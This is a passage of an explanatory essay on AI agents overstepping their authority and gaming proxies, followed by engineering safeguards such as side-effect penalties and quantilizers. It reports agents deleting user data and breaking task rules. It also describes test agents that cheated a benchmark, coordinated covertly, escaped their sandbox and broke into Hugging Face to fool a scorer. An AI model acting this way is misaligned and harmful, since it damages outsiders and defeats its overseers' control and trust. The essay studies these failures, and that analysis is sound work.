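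Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and he thought the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones. In saying this, he conceded that tools may lose to agents, and so far the market has matched Gwern's forecast better than Karnofsky's.

### How often agents overstep

In 2026, a coding agent working on a migration at a company called PocketOS deleted the live database and its backup in nine seconds, without anyone confirming the deletion. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). In November, a law professor asked an agent to renumber some pages, and it deleted the whole syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

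*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how common such accidents are, which news stories cannot show, using 500 harmless requests and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords for a live service. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding products tested deleted the passwords.

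Qu and colleagues counted a run as overstepping if the agent made any change the user had not authorised or read certain sensitive files without authorisation. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent overstepped, for the three language models they tested in all four products.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
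| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the other products, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a cautious one. The automatic scoring was also somewhat too strict. When a person checked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of those flagged as oversteps turned out to be acceptable, all in one type of scenario.

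Stating the limits in the request reduced overstepping, but the size of the effect depended on the scenarios. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request stated what the user allowed, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs when it didn't. With more varied scenarios and wording, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

Qu and colleagues treat this behaviour as separate from reward hacking, since deleting the passwords did not raise the agent's score on anything. The agent more likely misjudged how much "tidy up" covered, as a hurried new employee might. An agent can therefore do serious damage without optimising hard or pursuing an instrumental subgoal, simply because it has more access than the job needs.

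*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes "action overreach", such as phoning an airport when the user did not ask for a call, from "data overreach", such as reading somebody's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Data overreach can leave no visible damage, so an owner may never notice it.

Agents overstep for a different reason when a rule prevents them from reaching the goal. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule in their instructions. Depending on the model, agents broke the rules in 13 to 66 per cent of runs. Caldwell and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how often the agents would break the rules if they also had a permitted way to reach the goal.

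The more capable models did not always break more rules. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did 10 percentage points better than its Sonnet 4.6 when no rules applied, yet its rate of staying within the rules was 35.6 percentage points higher. Rule-breaking therefore depends on something in how Anthropic built or trained the two models, as well as on their ability to find a forbidden route.

In a third study, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that in 19.2 per cent of runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted, as SmarterArticles reports. The three studies used different tasks and definitions, so their results can't be combined into a single rate.

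### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, with no access to the internet.

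Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found weaknesses in software they shared, used that software to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

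Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse these, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its analysis may contain errors they did not catch.

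In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to "a rather narrow testing goal". The later investigations found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the benchmark's published description and concluded that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

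An agent that only maximises its score has more reason to break the rules when its task is impossible. Suppose legitimate work has no chance of success and a forbidden method has a 2 per cent chance. The forbidden method has the higher expected score, and would even if its chance were one in a million. The result changes if the penalty for breaking the rules is large enough, or if the agent gets credit for stopping and reporting that the task is impossible.

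According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got into some of the company's internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI took the main model out of use, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

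### Comparison with Omohundro's robot

These agents met the requirements of Omohundro's argument much better than any chess engine does, because they could model systems outside the task and act on them. The table compares their behaviour with what he expected of the chess robot.

| Omohundro's chess robot | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Breaks into computers and gathers resources | Did so, and shared credentials and computing power |
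| May tamper with the record of its wins | Researched ways to fool the scorer, and altered small parts of their own transcripts in tests |
| Resists being switched off | OpenAI describes no attempt to do so; some agents put their own runs at risk to help others |
| Copies itself | OpenAI describes no attempt to do so; agents recruited others that were already running |
| Protects its goal from change | Often took on goals from other agents |
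| Gives no weight to anything its goal omits | Often recognised that the attack was wrong; some refused to join |

OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the whole group. Omohundro's prediction about resources fits this finding best. Gathering such resources is close to what he means by an instrumental subgoal, one that helps with almost any purpose.

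The absence of resistance to shutdown is weak evidence against him, because OpenAI's account does not show that these agents could foresee a shutdown, or had the means and a reason to prevent it. The agents that risked their own runs are harder to reconcile with his view. Some tried to take down the program they were supposed to attack because the result might help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own task. A robot that counted only its own wins would not do this, though an agent that had adopted the group's aims might.

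The agents were also much less consistent than Omohundro's chess robot, which could not have had moral scruples. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside the test, and it paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents called the attack unethical and left, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

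Omohundro's robot works out its subgoals by reasoning about what would help it win, but the agents may have learned some of their behaviour in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. The agents planned the details of the attack as they went, but trial and error had probably already made them more likely to look for such shortcuts.

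### Did the agents "go rogue"?

In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it," and adds that its way out was to cheat. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. OpenAI's findings support this emphasis on people's choices, since the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product.

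Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model developed malicious goals. He told Stokel-Walker that attacking another firm was clearly not an acceptable way to do the job.

The agents' instructions support Hobbhahn's description. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent was instructed to use one specific weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length and tried very hard to get around it. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task. Saying that they did what OpenAI asked is therefore misleading, because they were trying to get a passing score, which was OpenAI's proxy for the ability it wanted to measure.

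The incident matches the thought experiments in important respects. The agents had a narrow goal, nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and they did so because they expected it to help them pass a test. But a test of hacking is less innocent than a game of chess, and OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' reluctance to hack. Broersen could reasonably compare the agents to his armed drone that learns chess, since people had supplied the dangerous ability for another purpose.

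OpenAI reports a milder case that is closer to the chess robot. During training, it gave an agent an ordinary programming task, recreating a software package. The agent exploited an unknown weakness in its testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent had asked whether this was allowed, then dismissed the question with "We just need solve. Fine."

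Persistence seems to be part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their environment, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside those limits. In one example, the model was working on a benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model after seeing failures that its tests had not caught.

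The two readings of the Hugging Face incident largely agree on the facts. Neither requires the agents to have had malicious goals, and Woodward and Hobbhahn both accept that the agents cheated. Both also hold OpenAI responsible. Woodward called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far, and Hobbhahn said a company building AI has to be able to contain it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

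People still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the agents' behaviour and how much to the conditions OpenAI created. The incident complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a badly behaved system would fail its early tests before anybody trusted it with important work. These agents did fail an early test, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model. But the agents broke into another company's systems during the test, so testing can protect outsiders only if the agents cannot escape the test environment.

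## Do ordinary engineering safeguards keep the problem small?

Kaufman complained that every story about a disastrous AI invites the question "why wouldn't you just" prevent it. Engineers have tried for decades to stop software from causing disasters, and judging by their accident reports, it is hard to do.

### Accidents without an optimiser

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined five accidents between 1996 and 1999. She writes that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and other industries, have involved flaws in the requirements, the written statements of what the software must do. In such cases the software does what its designers intended, but the intended behaviour is unsafe.

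The loss of Mars Polar Lander was probably one of these. A sensor in each leg was meant to detect touchdown, and the software then had to shut off the engines within 50 milliseconds to keep the lander from tipping over. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this signal. The software most likely treated it as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres up, so that the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

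An incomplete requirement resembles an incomplete proxy, and writing the code more carefully corrects neither. But the lander, unlike an optimiser, was not searching for the gap. Leveson adds that specifications rarely describe what software must not do, and that industry practice often forbids including such statements.

Fast software can also do great damage without pursuing a score. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges in smaller pieces. The US securities regulator, the SEC, found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that the router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete and did not retest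 the function. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server.

That server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out pieces of them after they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades, an average of roughly 19,000 per order. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

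The case shows how much damage an ordinary mistake can do when a program is fast and has access to a market. It is not evidence about reward hacking, because the router was not optimising anything. A simple check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. Instead, Knight relied on staff watching a screen that did not display the limits.

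### Patching the proxy

The most obvious answer to a bad proxy is to correct it, as the owner of the spam filter did by penalizing lost mail. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this kind of repair on a simulated robot in a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one containing a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt, carry one load at a time and empty it into the bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. The true objective is the number of loads that reach the bin, but the proxy is a cheap sensor's count of squares that do not look dirty. The robot therefore earns a point as soon as it picks up or hides dirt, and nothing for emptying the load into the bin.

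Osei trained a small neural network on the sensor's count. In its final run, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered nothing. Osei then deducted two points whenever the robot covered dirt or ended a run still carrying some. Hiding dirt earned one point from the sensor, so the robot now lost one point overall each time it did this. The retrained robot also scored 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four loads.

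Osei reports that the repair removed both exploits, hiding dirt and picking it up without delivering it. But the retrained robot still received one penalty, and since it used no rugs, it must have ended the run carrying a load. It may have run out of time, because it also left one dirty square untouched. The repair clearly ended the use of rugs, but the evidence that it removed the other exploit is weaker.

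In this small world, the penalties measure the proxy's error exactly:

rise in the sensor's count = loads delivered + number of penalties

For the retrained robot, the equation is 3 = 2 + 1. If a designer also capped the robot's penalties at K per run, the robot would be certain to deliver at least the rise in the sensor's count minus K. This unusually strong guarantee holds because the robot can only deliver, hide or keep dirt that disappears from the sensor's view. Osei deliberately built the gap between sensor and objective, and so could list every way to exploit it. If the robot could also tip dirt into a neighbour's garden, the equation would no longer hold and the penalty would not cover that dirt.

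The penalty was not enough by itself either. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations by a program that always used the bin. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the original level. Osei also trained and tested the robot on a single layout, so the repair might not work on another.

Organisations can fix a known problem too narrowly. When the SEC (2013) announced Knight's $12 million penalty, it said the firm had reacted to earlier incidents too narrowly and had not adequately considered their root causes.

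### Restricting what the system can do

An owner can instead limit what a system is able to do, which works even if the proxy is badly chosen. For example, a mail server can let a spam filter move messages to a folder but not delete them, whatever the value of λ. The server itself has to enforce the limit, though. Summer Yue's agent was only told to wait for approval, and it deleted her messages anyway.

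Removing functions that nobody needs is an easy way to restrict a program. In four of the five accidents that Leveson studied, the software included an unnecessary function or ran one when it was not needed. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because of a function that, like Power Peg at Knight, it did not need. The function was part of guidance software reused from Ariane 4 and was useful only before lift-off. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the function produced a number too large for the software to store. The main computer shut down, as it was designed to do after an error, and so did the backup, because it was running the same software on the same data.

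A system with a broader job is harder to restrict. An agent that answers letters has to be able to send them, and limiting it to harmless ones requires somebody to define harm. *Correlated Proxies* makes this objection to constraints in general, arguing that they replace the difficulty of designing a reward with that of choosing the right constraints and weights.

The owner could approve every action instead. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes 15 seconds, the owner spends 50 minutes a day on approvals. Approving only the actions that the agent cannot undo would be much quicker, but the owner has to know which ones they are. Even reading can be irreversible, as with a link that works only once. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that recent tests of agents' side effects treat an unnecessary read as, at worst, a wasted step. It tests five models on tasks in which a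 read can remove a change that the agent needs, and the agent cannot undo the loss.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes recent arguments for labeling each tool's effects in its interface. It also reports that researchers have mostly looked for language-model agents' side effects only when evaluating them. Its own experiments approach the problem through training, but none of the trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when new tasks left this ambiguous.

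Asking does not always make an agent less useful, as OpenHands showed in Qu and colleagues' tests of coding products.

### Penalising side effects

If nobody can list every harmful action, a designer can try to penalise large effects of any kind. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, do this by giving the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent does not pursue these goals. It estimates how well it could achieve each one, which they call its attainable utility, and loses points for any action that changes these estimates:

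adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing)

R(a) is the task reward for action a, and Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking that action. Qᵢ(nothing) is the same estimate if the agent does nothing for one step. Σ sums over all the auxiliary goals, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can earn 1 point by crossing a room in a straight line, which breaks a vase, or 0.9 points by going around it. If the robot does nothing, its attainable utilities add up to 20. Breaking the vase changes them by 8 in total, and going around changes them by 1. With λ at 0.67, the value that Turner and colleagues normally use, the straight line is worth 1 − 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.73. The detour is worth about 0.87, so the robot goes around the vase even though nobody specified a penalty for breaking vases. If λ were below about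 0.29, the robot would break the vase.

The formula penalises increases in attainable utility as well as decreases. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more of almost any goal than one about to be shut down, so the penalty discourages disabling the switch. It would discourage gathering resources for the same reason. Both are among the instrumental subgoals Omohundro expected his chess robot to have.

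Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An agent without the penalty pushed a crate into a corner from which it could not retrieve it, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full version of the method avoided all three and passed two tests for perverse behaviour that a penalty might cause, such as rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back. The researchers chose the auxiliary goals at random, and in one world as few as five were enough. This suggests that many goals depend on the same things, so protecting some goals tends to protect others.

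A simpler version, which looked only one step ahead, disabled the switch. Disabling it immediately barely changed what the agent could achieve, because the agent could also wait and disable it on the next move. The full version avoided this mistake by looking up to nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, which no agent has outside a simulation. When λ was above 1, the penalty was too strong and the agent never finished its task.

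The method works only if the system can safely do nothing, which a car on a motorway cannot. It also penalises intended effects along with accidental ones. This matters little if the job is to cross a room, but a great deal if it is to reorganise a warehouse.

### Limiting the search

Marklund and colleagues proved that pursuing a weak proxy only loosely can still improve the outcome, and designers have several ways to loosen the pursuit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises one by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, which was previously called the Singularity Institute. A "quantilizer" begins with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same position. It ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. The rule limits how much more often it can take any action:

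probability under the quantilizer ≤ ordinary probability / q

Suppose people tidying an inbox delete the whole archive once in 10,000 times, and doing so gets the best possible spam score. An agent that always chose the highest-scoring action would delete the archive every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 1,000 times, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 100. More generally, Taylor showed that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that from ordinary behaviour.

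The limit applies to each choice separately, so an agent with q = 0.1 that made 1,000 such choices a day might delete an archive every day. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The method depends heavily on which actions the designer treats as ordinary.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization's guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. The guarantee holds if the proxy may overrate actions but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If neither error is limited, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

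Carey tested quantilizers on three games. In Hopper, the true objective was to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agent in all three games. They did substantially better than imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two, including Video Pinball, the only game where quantilizers had any theoretical guarantee. A quantilizer that does no better than imitation is safer than a maximiser, but its owner gains nothing from using the proxy.

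Another method starts from a policy the designer already trusts and penalises the agent for departing from it. Developers of language models already use a version of this, which keeps a model's answers statistically close to those it gave earlier in training. *Correlated Proxies* provides a guarantee for a stricter version:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − d × √(1 − r²)) / r

The proxy gain and the true gain are both improvements over the trusted policy, measured in standard deviations. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward under that policy is r, and d is the agent's distance from the policy, measured as the square root of the χ² divergence. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and d = 1.2, the true gain is at least (1 − 1.2 × 0.6)/0.8, or 0.35. If the same proxy gain requires d = 2, the lower limit falls to −0.25, and the designer can no longer rule out a loss.

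The penalty compares the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they take in each. This matters for a program that controls insulin, because slightly smaller doses can gradually lead to dangerous blood-sugar levels even though every dose looks nearly normal. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in three simulations, with the figures for traffic and blood glucose in thousands.

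| Agent | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the proxy | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Follows the trusted policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Maximises the proxy, with a penalty for departing from the trusted policy | −1.2 | −10.7 | −47.6 |
| Trains on the true reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain in every case. But these results use the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing it required the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. In the epidemic simulation, the agent improved only about a sixth as much as one trained on the true reward.

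The guarantee also requires the agent to avoid anything the trusted policy would never do. This restriction is reasonable for routine work, but it could defeat the purpose of using a very capable system, whose main promise, as Marklund and colleagues write, is that it could do things humans do not know how to do.

### Does correction keep pace?

People who trust ordinary safeguards, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect failures to appear while they are still small and easy to correct. The history of reward hacking mostly supports this expectation. Marklund and colleagues, who worry about catastrophe, accept that designers can typically solve reward hacking by modifying the objective. The repair of the health-care algorithm also supports the expectation.

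In the accidents described above, warnings often appeared early, but people did not act on them. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about a Power Peg error, starting an hour and a half before the market opened. Leveson describes similar lapses at NASA, where navigation files for Mars Climate Orbiter contained suspicious data months before the spacecraft was lost in 1999.

She also found that success made organisations less careful. The office responsible for the Titan rocket had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing, partly because the software was "mature, stable" and had caused no trouble. An error in that software then left a military satellite in a useless orbit. A long record without accidents is therefore not proof that a system is safe, because people may have stopped checking it.

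Critics of the optimistic view argue that a patch covers only the failures someone has already seen or imagined. This matters most when the damage is permanent. In Turner and colleagues' example, a factory robot with a faulty reward breaks expensive equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards does not repair the equipment. More capable agents may also find failures that weaker ones could not, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped a test environment that was supposed to be closed.

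Researchers could test this part of the dispute by building a task with many possible exploits, patching the ones a learner finds, training a more capable learner and repeating the process. Correction would be keeping pace if each round produced fewer and milder exploits and the patches also blocked some that nobody had seen. If every stronger learner found as many new exploits as the last, or if each new exploit did more damage than earlier ones the first time it was used, correction would be falling behind. Osei's study amounts to one round of this experiment, with exploits the designer knew about from the start.

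The critics also argue that competition rewards owners who give their systems wider permissions. Gwern's point about slow human approval is a reason to expect this, but the evidence is mixed. Waymo's caution seems to have helped it against more aggressive rivals. Pressure to save money and time did contribute to the loss of Mars Polar Lander, though by weakening checks rather than widening permissions.

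Firms' own records would be more informative because they could show whether owners keep approval steps after an agent has worked well for several months, and whether customers leave suppliers that insist on those steps. If owners routinely remove the steps and cautious suppliers lose business, the critics could be right about the overall danger even if every individual patch works.
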